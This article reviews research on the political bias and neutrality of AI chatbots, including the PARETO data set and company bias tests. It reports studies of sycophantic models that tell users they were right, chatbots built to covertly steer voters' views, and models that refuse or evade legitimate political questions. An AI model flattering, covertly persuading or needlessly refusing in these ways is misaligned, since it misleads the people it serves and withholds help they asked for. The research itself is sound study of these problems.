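Another, more charitable explanation is that someone who learns an adviser may be biased has good reason to ask harder questions, and the definition of "argumentative" included demanding justification. The transcript scores can't show whether a user was a careful sceptic or a loyal partisan. They also can't show that arguing caused the drop in persuasion, because the researchers randomly assigned the warnings but not the arguing.

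The warnings affected more than the topic under discussion. After the strong warning, participants found ChatGPT 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and were 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use it to challenge their opinions again. Their general trust in AI chatbots fell by 0.10, and their support for policymakers' use of AI fell by 0.24. These changes are modest, but people who avoid further conversations also miss later corrections, and the experiment couldn't measure that loss.

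The lost persuasion can be harmful or helpful, depending on what the chatbot is arguing for. ChatGPT was defending a consensus among economists, so the warnings left more people with views that most economists reject. The same warnings might protect people from a chatbot that spreads falsehoods.

The participants read the warning on a survey page, just before a single conversation. Outside a study, the accuser is often a politician, whom some people distrust more than they distrust ChatGPT. A Democrat might ignore Trump's complaint about woke AI, or even think better of a chatbot because he attacked it. On the other hand, people may hear the same accusation for years, while these participants read it once.

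### When a chatbot's politics mattered less

In experiments by He and colleagues, most of a fact-checking chatbot's verdicts changed people's trust in headlines by about the same amount regardless of the chatbot's political lean. Results from DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group also suggest that suspicion of bias doesn't always prevent persuasion. Republicans in that group were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party, yet ChatGPT persuaded members of both parties.

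Part of the conflict comes from how the researchers describe their results. For true headlines, the difference between politically close and distant chatbots was a Cliff's delta of 0.11, which counts as negligible. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strong warning had an effect of 0.22 standard deviations (*d*). If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a standard formula converts one measure into the other, where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value:

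*Cliff's delta ≈ 2 × Φ(d / √2) − 1 ≈ 0.13*

By this measure, the two effects are almost the same size. The warning's effect sounds larger because 28% is a share of the persuasion that occurred without a warning, whereas Cliff's delta measures an effect relative to all the variation between people. The conversion is rough, since many answers in the ChatGPT experiment probably clustered at zero. It also doesn't explain why the chatbot's politics made no clear difference for the false headlines.

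If a real difference remains, several features of the experiments could explain it, but nobody has tested them against each other. In the study by He and colleagues, participants could infer a lean from the answers and source labels, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison told participants outright that ChatGPT might be biased against their side. An explicit accusation may make people feel they have a side to defend.

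The tasks also differed. ChatGPT tried to talk people out of an opinion they already held, sometimes on a question involving values, such as whether the government should cut spending when money is short. The fact-checking chatbots only gave verdicts on news headlines, with sources.

Even fact-checks can provoke partisan reactions, as Grok's did in the experiment by Renault and colleagues. Participants may have already been familiar with years of public argument about Musk. If so, Grok's name could have affected them much as a warning about bias would.

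## Can a chatbot seem neutral when it is not?

Accusing a chatbot of bias can make people see bias in its answers, but people also overlook bias that is there. They are likely to miss it when the chatbot takes their side, when its sources hide their political leanings, or when it doesn't seem to be persuading anyone. Labels and comparisons make bias easier to spot, but it may still influence people who notice it.

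### When the chatbot agrees

Sycophancy is a bias toward whoever is asking. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 11 models, partly with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The study used only posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told 51% of these people that they were not at fault.

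Two experiments then tested how people respond to such answers. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read an AI response that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

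The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the flattering AI than with the critical one.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
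| Willingness to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |

"Trust in the AI's morals" included its truthfulness and integrity, so it resembles the trustworthiness part of source credibility. In this sense, participants trusted a chatbot more when it had been instructed to side with them.

Participants also wrote short reflections on the AI. Some described the flattering version as "objective" or "fair", and one praised its "helpful guidance free from bias". Such remarks appeared in 7% of reflections on the flattering AI and 8% of those on the critical one, not a statistically significant difference. Most people didn't raise the subject, so these figures can't show how many considered either AI objective.

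The critical chatbot in the real-conflict experiment wasn't neutral either, because it was instructed to find fault. The experiment therefore compared two biased chatbots, so we can't tell whether participants liked flattery or disliked criticism. A third, balanced version would have helped. But the flattering version was realistic. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same conversations to the standard GPT-4o and GPT-5, those models endorsed people's actions about as often as the flattering version did.

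### Why agreement doesn't look like an opinion

People often experience their opinions as facts about the world, a tendency psychologists call naive realism. Someone who thinks a flatmate was rude, for example, regards the rudeness as a fact about the flatmate. To that person, a chatbot that agrees seems to have understood the situation, and bias is a convenient explanation for one that disagrees.

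A simple model shows what follows if readers partly treat their own position as the neutral point:

*perceived lean = position of the answer − w × position of the reader*

Here *w* ranges from 0, for a reader who ignores their own views, to 1, for a reader who treats them as the exact centre. The table sets *w* to 0.5 and uses an invented scale on which negative numbers are liberal and positive numbers are conservative.

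| Position of the answer | Lean seen by a liberal at −2 | Lean seen by a conservative at +2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (somewhat liberal) | 0 | −2 |
| 0 (balanced) | +1 | −1 |
| +1 (somewhat conservative) | +2 | 0 |

The balanced answer produces the hostile media effect, since each reader thinks it favours the other side. A chatbot that gave the liberal the first answer and the conservative the last would look perfectly neutral to both. This is a realistic worry because the audit described earlier found that AI models' answers move to the right when the person asking seems to be a conservative Republican. This account of readers is too simple to describe everyone, though. Many Democrats saw a Democratic slant in anonymous answers, so people can sometimes recognise a lean toward their own side.

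Flattery is also hard to notice because much of it consists of leaving things out. In the real-conflict experiment, the flattering chatbot suggested considering the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the critical chatbot did. A user who hasn't thought about that perspective is unlikely to notice that it is missing. Omissions may be hard to notice in political answers too, since participants in the study by Stray and colleagues rated an answer that argued only for their own side almost as fair as one that presented both.

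### When the sources hide their politics

A user who distrusts a chatbot's opinions can check its sources, but this doesn't help much if the sources are disguised. On September 25, 2026, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit in Politico called *'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms*. "Pink slime" is a nickname for partisan websites made to look like local newspapers.

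Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that analysts collected 168 answers from seven chatbots, using election prompts that involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning partisan news sites. At least one such site was cited in 48.2% of the answers, but only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site.

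ChatGPT cited these sites in 70.8% of its answers, the highest rate, and Grok in 29.2%, the lowest. The percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, which would mean 17 answers for ChatGPT and seven for Grok. Claude's 50% and Gemini's 41.7% would then be only two answers apart, so differences that small mean little.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. These add up to the 48.2% total, which implies that no answer cited both kinds. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. A chatbot could therefore produce left-leaning answers by drawing on the most plentiful material, without favouring the left in any other way.

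A publication's name may not reveal its politics. In Alaska, an organisation called American Independent Media is behind The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, the local outlet that reported this, had to explain that it has no connection with The Alaska Independent.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a browser extension, for $4.95 a month, that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The analysts also chose prompts that involved known partisan sites, so the 48.2% is not an estimate of how often an ordinary question about an election would lead to such a site.

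A separate test by the American broadcaster NPR supports the main finding. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited a network of such sites in 19 responses about competitive House races, roughly half of those NPR collected. When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. NPR couldn't find out who ran the Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

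Companies can apparently avoid some of these sources. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoid promoting the sites in the network. Gemini still cited partisan sites in ten of NewsGuard's 24 answers, but NewsGuard's prompts involved different sites.

Neither test measured how readers reacted, but it is reasonable to infer that a link to what looks like a local newspaper makes an answer seem more neutral than a link to a campaign would.

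### Influence without persuasion

A chatbot can seem impartial because it doesn't appear to want anything, and this may also make people less guarded. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites 2025 research in which people saw chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuading than human sources, and so resisted opposing views less.

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) showed that a chatbot could shift voters' leanings without instructions to do so. During the 2024 presidential campaign, while Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic nominee, 695 registered voters discussed his and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. A control group of 240 wrote down their thoughts on political topics instead. Before and after, participants divided 100 points between the two candidates to show which way they leaned.

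After the conversations, Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points, and his lead in a simulated vote grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. The lead grew more because the researchers counted anyone above 50 points as a Biden voter, so moving from 50 to 51 added a whole vote. Compared with the control group, the conversations raised Biden's share by 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

Participants disagreed about whether the models were biased. One wrote that the AI had made valid points against Biden's record and "wasn't biased", while some Trump supporters complained of an obvious left-wing stance. Forty-two Biden supporters said the model had mostly agreed with them, compared with six Trump supporters. If naive realism applies here, many Biden supporters would have taken this agreement as a sign of the model's good judgement.

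A less obvious lean may have influenced Trump supporters more. Llama 3, the most pro-Biden of the three models, raised Biden's share among them by only 0.8 points, while GPT-4, the least pro-Biden, raised it by 3.3. But Claude 3, whose lean was between those two, raised it by 3.5, so the pattern isn't consistent. Among neutral participants, Llama 3 had the largest effect, at 7 points, and GPT-4 had no significant effect.

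The study can't show that the models' political lean caused the shift, because an impartial adviser could also move voters if the facts it presented happened to favour one candidate. The models are long out of date, and an effect measured minutes after a conversation may not have lasted until election day.

### Deliberately slanted models

To isolate the effect of a chatbot's political lean, Fisher, Feng and colleagues randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 (*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, 2024). They didn't tell participants that the chatbot might be biased.

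Each participant did two tasks, in random order. In one, they asked the chatbot about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In the other, they acted as a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and got feedback from the chatbot on their plan. Participants' budgets moved toward the chatbot's politics even when those politics opposed their own. On average, Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

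All three versions used much the same persuasion techniques, including appeals to values and to authority, but they emphasised different things. The conservative version mentioned "the safety of our citizens", for example, while the liberal one mentioned "a more equitable society". A user looking for aggressive arguments would therefore have found little difference between a slanted version and the neutral one.

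Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the model had been biased. Of those who had used a slanted version, 54% answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". Random guessing would produce about 50%, because the other two answers were "likely no" and "definitely no". A fair measure of detection would subtract the share of people who called the neutral version biased.

In Fisher and colleagues' study, participants who noticed the chatbot's bias moved toward its position about as much as those who didn't. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, by contrast, a strong warning about bias cut persuasion by 28%. Fewer than 200 people in Fisher and colleagues' study used a slanted version, so a reduction of that size could easily have gone undetected. Participants may also have noticed the bias only after it had influenced them, or because they happened to get the most one-sided answers.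 DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned their warning at random and showed it before the conversation, so their experiment is better evidence on whether awareness helps.

Knowing about AI offered weak protection at best. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less influenced on the conservative topics, but the other differences were marginal or absent. The researchers recommend AI education on this basis, but their evidence doesn't go that far. They relied on people's own estimates of their knowledge, and people who claim to know more may differ in other ways, such as confidence.

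*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) also tested chatbots with a hidden agenda. One chatbot argued for higher spending by appealing to economic stability and national strength, and another argued for shifting money to domestic priorities. Both changed some participants' opinions, and participants often treated them as neutral aides. But conservatives were more likely to reject the case for lower spending, and liberals resisted the case for higher spending. This suggests that people can resist an argument they dislike without suspecting that someone told the chatbot to make it.

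### When people do notice

Users can often identify a chatbot's politics when they have help. Most participants in the study by He and colleagues could tell the left-leaning fact-checker from the right-leaning one, but they had colour-coded badges showing each source's political leaning. The readers who saw a slant in anonymous answers from ordinary models were comparing two answers side by side. Someone reading a single answer that cites the Kalamazoo Beacon has no badges and no second answer to compare it with.

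The strongest evidence that people notice a chatbot's bias without being told about it comes from a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). For eight weeks, participants used a chatbot that covertly tried to influence their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it come up. Participants still rated this chatbot as more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their political views barely changed.

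This suggests that a company can't easily make its chatbot influential without users noticing. If the chatbot brings up politics more often or argues harder, it will probably persuade more people, but more people will also notice. The earlier experiments may have exaggerated the danger because every participant had to discuss politics.

However, a chatbot that raises basic income unprompted is conspicuous, as Grok was when it brought up South Africa in a reply about baseball. A slanted answer to a question the user asked is probably harder to spot. The field experiment is therefore reassuring about unsolicited persuasion, but less reassuring about slanted answers to voters who ask which candidate has the better housing plan.

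### What a reputation for neutrality is worth

If people readily noticed bias, their belief that a chatbot is neutral would be good evidence that it is. The reflections in the sycophancy experiments allow a rough check. Suppose someone has to guess whether a participant used the flattering AI or the critical one, starting from even odds, and then learns that the participant called it objective. The probability that it was the flattering one becomes:

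*7 / (7 + 8) ≈ 47%*

It was 50% before, so the participant's opinion reveals almost nothing about which way the AI was biased.

High perceived neutrality is not evidence that a chatbot is neutral. Surveying more users doesn't help if they all miss the chatbot's lean for the same reason, such as not knowing what the Kalamazoo Beacon is. A sycophantic chatbot could also earn high ratings from supporters of both parties by telling each group what it wants to hear.

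Differences in ratings can still be informative, as when the field experiment compared its covert persuader with a control. But to find a lean that users have missed, researchers need evidence other than users' impressions. They can give a chatbot the same question from users with different politics, trace who owns the sites it cites, or measure people's opinions before and after they use it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* also recommends independent audits that repeat the same prompts over time, because a company that starts using its chatbot to persuade people has to change the chatbot's answers.

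## What makes an answer look fair to people who disagree?

People on opposite sides of a political issue often approve of the same answer if it describes each side's view briefly and respectfully and endorses neither. This is the main finding Stray and colleagues report from their PARETO data set. Each side likes such an answer only slightly less than one that argues for its own position. But the study covered questions of value. In a dispute about facts, an answer that satisfies both sides may mislead them.

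### The questions and the answers

Stray and colleagues chose 20 policy issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control, labor unions and school vouchers. For each issue, they sorted participants into two sides using one question similar to those pollsters ask. A participant's side therefore depended on their view of the issue, not their party, which matters because most participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others.

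The researchers then collected ten questions per issue, almost all adapted from Reddit posts. Two of the ten were neutral, and the others leaned mildly or strongly to one side. One was "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" Five models answered each question in about 150 words, without being told which stance to take. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer. It made the balanced answer by condensing the two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length and adding a short opening and a closing remark about trade-offs.

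Each of the 7,434 participants read four of the resulting 1,600 answers and rated their agreement with seven statements about each, for a total of 208,152 ratings. The main results use the ratings for the statement "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the five-point scale to scores from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing and 0.75 means agreeing.

### Maximum equal approval

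Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of equally, and as much as possible. Equal approval alone would be too easy to achieve, since a refusal might annoy both sides equally. They therefore first discard any answer if another would raise approval on one side without lowering it on the other. Among the remaining answers, called the Pareto frontier, any gain in approval on one side means a loss on the other.

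If *s₁* and *s₂* are the two sides' approval scores, the neutral answer is:

*the answer on the Pareto frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|*

The researchers call this the point of maximum equal approval. In theory there is only one such point, because moving along the frontier from one side's favourite answer to the other's steadily lowers the first side's approval and raises the second's. In practice, the researchers could compare only the eight kinds of answer they had tested, so a better compromise may exist.

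In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) drew partly on Wikipedia's policy that the main parties to a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately. He considered "objectivity" a poor alternative because a writer can mislead people by choosing which true facts to include. He also rejected the idea that a neutral chatbot should never change anyone's mind, since it would then have to hide good arguments.

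Stray originally wanted to ask people whether an answer fairly represented their view among others, and warned against asking whether it was the text they wanted. The study's statement "I approve of this AI response" is closer to the second question. However, the study also asked whether the answer was fair and whether it included the participant's view, and the balanced answer did well on those questions too, so the wording probably didn't determine the main result.

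### What each side gives up

The table gives average approval across the 20 issues. The last column shows the number of issues on which each kind of answer reached the Pareto frontier.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 |
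| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 |

GPT's default answers had the largest gap between the two sides' scores, at 0.12. Grok's had a gap of only 0.01, the same as the balanced answers. But both sides scored the balanced answers 0.08 higher than Grok's, so replacing Grok's answers with balanced ones would, on average, please both sides more.

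Liberals and conservatives approved of Grok's answers about equally on average, but a single score for the whole model wouldn't show how they differed by issue. Liberals approved more of its answers on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and conservatives approved more on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. Approval from whichever side was less satisfied on each issue averaged 0.56 for Grok and 0.67 for the balanced answers.

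The cost of balance is what people lose when they get a balanced answer instead of one that takes their side:

*loss = (approval of own side's answer − approval of balanced answer) / approval of own side's answer*

People approve of a balanced answer slightly less than one that favors their own side, but much more than one that favors the other side. Conservatives' approval falls from 0.74 for a conservative answer to 0.68 for a balanced one, and liberals' falls from 0.75 for a liberal answer to 0.69, a drop of about 8% in each group. Compared with an answer that favors the other side, a balanced answer raises approval by 0.21 points in both groups, from 0.47 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.48 to 0.69 among liberals.

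The balanced answer was the best compromise on 12 of the 20 issues. GPT's and Gemini's default answers were best on three each, and Claude's on two. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. These scores show only mild approval, because 0.68 is still below "agree". Participants were also more ready to call the answer fair than to say they could trust the AI or would use it again. But approval correlated with trust, so a company that improved one might also improve the other.

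### Where balance is harder

On some issues, approval fell much more when people got a balanced answer instead of one from their own side. It fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues conclude that these people disliked seeing the other side included at all. Some comments support this, such as the earlier one from a participant who saw only one side to school vouchers.

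Another possible reason is that the balanced answer had less room for each side's arguments. A one-sided answer could use all 150 words for one side's arguments, while a balanced one had to fit both sides, an opening and an ending into the same space. But this was true of every issue, so it doesn't explain why abortion was so much harder than the rest.

Participants also rated answers to charged questions lower than answers to neutral questions, especially when the models had no instructions about stance. It is unclear how much the answers themselves caused the lower ratings. The participants hadn't written the questions, and someone irritated by a stranger's loaded question may have marked down any reply to it. A person who types such a question usually shares its assumptions and might object to a reply that challenges them.

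The study's participants were all Americans recruited online, and they read each answer without being able to reply. The study also hid the models' names, so it can't show how people would react to a balanced answer from Grok. In the experiment by Renault and colleagues, Grok's name alone was enough to divide participants by party over its fact-checks.

### What people praised and disliked

Participants explained in their own words what they liked or disliked. Stray and colleagues used language models to sort the comments on answers that people had rated either very high or very low. The table shows some of the reasons and how often each came up.

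| Reason | Default | One-sided | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Liked answers** | | | |
| Clear and concise | 82% | 87% | 72% |
| Respectful, neutral tone | 75% | 78% | 88% |
| Presented both sides evenly | 29% | 14% | 66% |
| Agreed with the participant | 24% | 36% | 10% |
| Took a reasoned position | 20% | 26% | 9% |
| **Disliked answers** | | | |
| One-sided | 49% | 60% | 45% |
| Oversimplified | 43% | 39% | 45% |
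| Unclear or incoherent | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| Failed to answer the question | 15% | 10% | 18% |
| False balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |

Participants mentioned clarity and a calm tone more often than balance, even when the answer was balanced. How fair an answer seems may therefore depend on its manner as well as its content, although people who already like an answer may also be more likely to call it clear. Other participants praised directness, including one who liked that Grok had answered a question about gun control "without trying to sugar-coat it". A participant who approved of a balanced answer about taxing the wealthy said that it "did not favor either viewpoint".

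Wording could make an answer seem partisan. One participant objected to Claude calling the opposing view on birthright citizenship "deeply difficult to defend". Others complained about answers that dwelt on one group, such as women, or that applied cost-benefit reasoning to a moral question.

Only 4% of ratings for balanced answers were very low, compared with 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided ones. Participants saw the eight kinds of answer at random, so about 3,700 ratings were for balanced answers, and about 150 of those were very low. Roughly 70 of the very low ratings came with a complaint that the answer was one-sided, although both sides had paragraphs of the same length. These complaints look like the hostile media effect, but on a small scale. There were only about 15 complaints of false balance.

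### Other ways to approximate neutrality

Full neutrality may be impossible. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that every answer takes some position, that even a moderate answer is political, and that saying nothing tends to favour whoever is already stronger. They add that the ideal of neutrality itself assumes values such as tolerance, and that training introduces its own biases.

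These arguments show that no answer can be neutral by every standard, but some answers can come closer than others. Fisher and colleagues accept this and describe eight ways to approximate neutrality, each with a drawback.

| Technique | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | It frustrates users and may withhold useful information |
| Avoidance | It gives related information instead of an answer | It can confuse users or hint at a view |
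| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Answers get long, and someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | It labels a slanted answer as slanted | The slant can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and topics alike | Answers are generic and may still lean |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's politics | It can reinforce what users already think |
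| System transparency | The company documents the model's lean | The lean remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among chatbots with different leans | Users may get contradictory answers |

The balanced answers in PARETO are a form of reasonable pluralism. Maximum equal approval adds a way to choose between pluralist answers by asking the people whose views they describe. It also rules out reflective neutrality, because both sides have to judge the same text.

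Neutrality through a diversity of chatbots resembles the American press of the nineteenth century. In 1870, almost 90% of urban daily newspapers that covered politics openly advertised a party connection, according to research cited by Free Systems. Readers could in principle compare papers, as users could compare chatbots. But chatbot users on X choose along partisan lines, which suggests that many would consult only the one that matches their politics.

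Stray and colleagues would rather have a few sources that everyone trusts than many that are each trusted by only one side. They take this goal from conflict mediation, where a neutral go-between is useful because both parties will listen. But they also see a place for chatbots built for advocacy.

Equal approval can seem unfair when one side has much more power. Critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal groups alike preserves the existing order. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule helps minorities, because a small side's approval counts as much as a large one's. They add that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. This defence is reasonable when the weaker side is also the smaller one, but the weaker side isn't always smaller.

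### How companies test their own models

AI companies mostly use other models, instead of the public, to judge whether their chatbots are even-handed. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked from five political angles. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and looks for five faults:

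- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Among the older models, o3 had the worst average score, at 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is weak reassurance, because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If only 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could be biased.

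OpenAI, like Stray and colleagues, found that models did worse on charged questions. It described its models as close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted questions, but the default answers of a later model, GPT-5.4, had the widest approval gap in PARETO. The newer model may lean more, or the automated grader may miss things that people notice. The second explanation fits Andrew Hall's finding that automated grades often differ from what Americans perceive.

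Anthropic tests for political bias by comparing a model's answers to pairs of opposite requests. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and then to argue that the Act weakens it. A grader checks whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that the company admits there is no agreed definition of political bias and no agreed way to measure it.

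This test measures even-handedness, which is different from maximum equal approval. A model that wrote two equally strong partisan essays on request could score perfectly, although each essay would probably get low approval from the other side. GPT's one-sided answers in PARETO come close to this, with nearly mirror-image scores. Even-handedness is a good standard for someone who wants help with a speech, but it doesn't tell us what a chatbot should say to someone who asks about the law.

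The table compares the scores that Anthropic published in November 2025, as reported by Fortune (2025), with the approval gaps in PARETO.

| Company | Even-handedness score | Approval gap in favour of liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 0.07 |
| xAI | 96% | 0.01 |
| Anthropic | 94% | 0.06 |
| OpenAI | 89% | 0.12 |
| Meta | 66% | 0.10 |

OpenAI and Meta have the two lowest scores and the two widest gaps, which modestly supports both methods. With five companies, the same pair would come last on both measures one time in ten by chance, and the two studies mostly tested different versions of the models.

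Meta publishes less about political bias now than it did in 2025. When it released Llama 4 that April, it said it wanted the model to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Experts quoted in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) suspected that the company was trying to please the right. The tables of contents in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) and *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) list no test of political bias.

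The April report includes a test of "pluralistic" alignment. Meta gave Muse Spark demographic details about a person and nine of their past choices, then asked it to predict which of four answers that person would prefer. It was right about 40% of the time in each of five countries, compared with 25% for guessing. A model that does well on this test can adapt to each user, which is closer to reflective neutrality than to finding an answer that people on opposing sides both accept. Stray and colleagues say the data also contains no political questions.

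### Refusals and hedging

A company can make its chatbot look less partisan by having it refuse political questions, but users may not think this is fair. Fisher and colleagues note that refusals frustrate people, especially when the question was harmless, and can keep a minority group from learning its rights. Refusals are also biased if they are more common for one side. The Oversight Board found a similar imbalance when it asked models to criticise governments.

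PARETO didn't test refusals, so we don't know how they would score on its scale, but participants' comments offer a hint. Of the comments on default answers that people liked, 16% praised the AI for engaging with a controversial subject. The figure was 24% for one-sided answers, perhaps because those answers argued for the participant's own cause.

Meta has presented fewer refusals as progress, saying that Llama 4 refused under 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, according to EMARKETER's *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions*. But a model can stop refusing and still avoid the question. Fisher and colleagues give the example of someone who asks what share of a budget should go to schools and is told only that schools serve children aged 5 to 18. Even an answer that only stated the current share could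 seem to endorse it.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5, used as an automated grader, sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude, Anthropic's usual grader, judged these cases differently. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on whether such answers count as even-handed.

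Hedging is a milder way to avoid taking a position, and its effect depends on the question. Two-sided answers did well on the divisive issues in PARETO, but hedging makes less sense where almost everyone agrees. Fisher and colleagues asked older models about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought models should answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7% of the time, while GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. However, GPT-4o also classified the answers, and people who checked a sample agreed with its classifications only 75% of the time.

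### Approval is not truth

The most serious objection to maximum equal approval is that people can approve of something false. One example is the dispute over Gavin Newsom's photographs of sleeping soldiers, which were genuine. The approval scores in this table are invented.

| Answer | Newsom's supporters | Newsom's critics |
|---|---|---|
| The photographs are genuine | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Some people say they are genuine, others say they are old | 0.60 | 0.60 |
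| The photographs are from 2021 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

All three answers are on the Pareto frontier, because neither side can gain from a switch without the other losing. The rule selects the middle answer because both sides approve of it equally. But that answer suggests that the evidence is evenly divided when it isn't, which critics of journalism call false balance.

Stray and colleagues reply that they designed the rule for disputes about values, and that most controversial questions involve values somewhere. They also expect the rule to encourage accuracy, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. In the example, Newsom's supporters would object to the middle answer and approve of it less.

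But Newsom's critics can protest too. The rule counts approval whether or not people have good reasons for it, so a mistaken objection to a true answer counts as much as a correct objection to a false one. The rule favors accurate answers only if people approve of accuracy even when it hurts their side. Suppose the first answer explained that the San Francisco Chronicle had published the photographs the same day, and this raised the critics' approval from 0.40 to 0.65. Both sides would then prefer the first answer to the middle one, which would drop off the frontier.

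There is some reason to hope for this, because He and colleagues found that a fact-checker's verdict changed people's trust in headlines even when they thought it leaned the other way. But people may accept a correction without approving of it, and some X users attacked Grok for correcting itself about these photographs. In PARETO, only 13% of comments on the balanced answers that people liked mentioned factual accuracy, and 3% mentioned supporting evidence. Participants might have cared more about both if the questions had been factual. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that it remains to be tested whether their rule promotes true beliefs.

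Their rule also needs a way to exclude fringe beliefs, or every answer about the shape of the Earth would have to include the view that it is flat. They suggest including positions according to how many people hold them. If an answer has room for *k* positions and the population is *n* people, any position shared by at least *n/k* people would be included. With room for five positions, the threshold is 20% of the population. This would exclude the belief that the Earth is flat, but not a popular false belief about an election.

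Stray and colleagues defend including even dangerous ideas if they have enough supporters, because people shut out of democratic debate may turn against it. They make an exception for cases such as incitement to violence. This is a good argument for telling readers that many people hold a belief, but a weaker one for presenting the belief so favourably that its supporters approve of the answer as much as everyone else does. A chatbot can describe a false belief respectfully and still say that it is false.

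One solution is to check answers for accuracy first and apply maximum equal approval only to those that pass. In the example, only the first answer would remain, and the company could still look for the wording that Newsom's critics disliked least. But people who distrust whoever does the checking may distrust the answer too.
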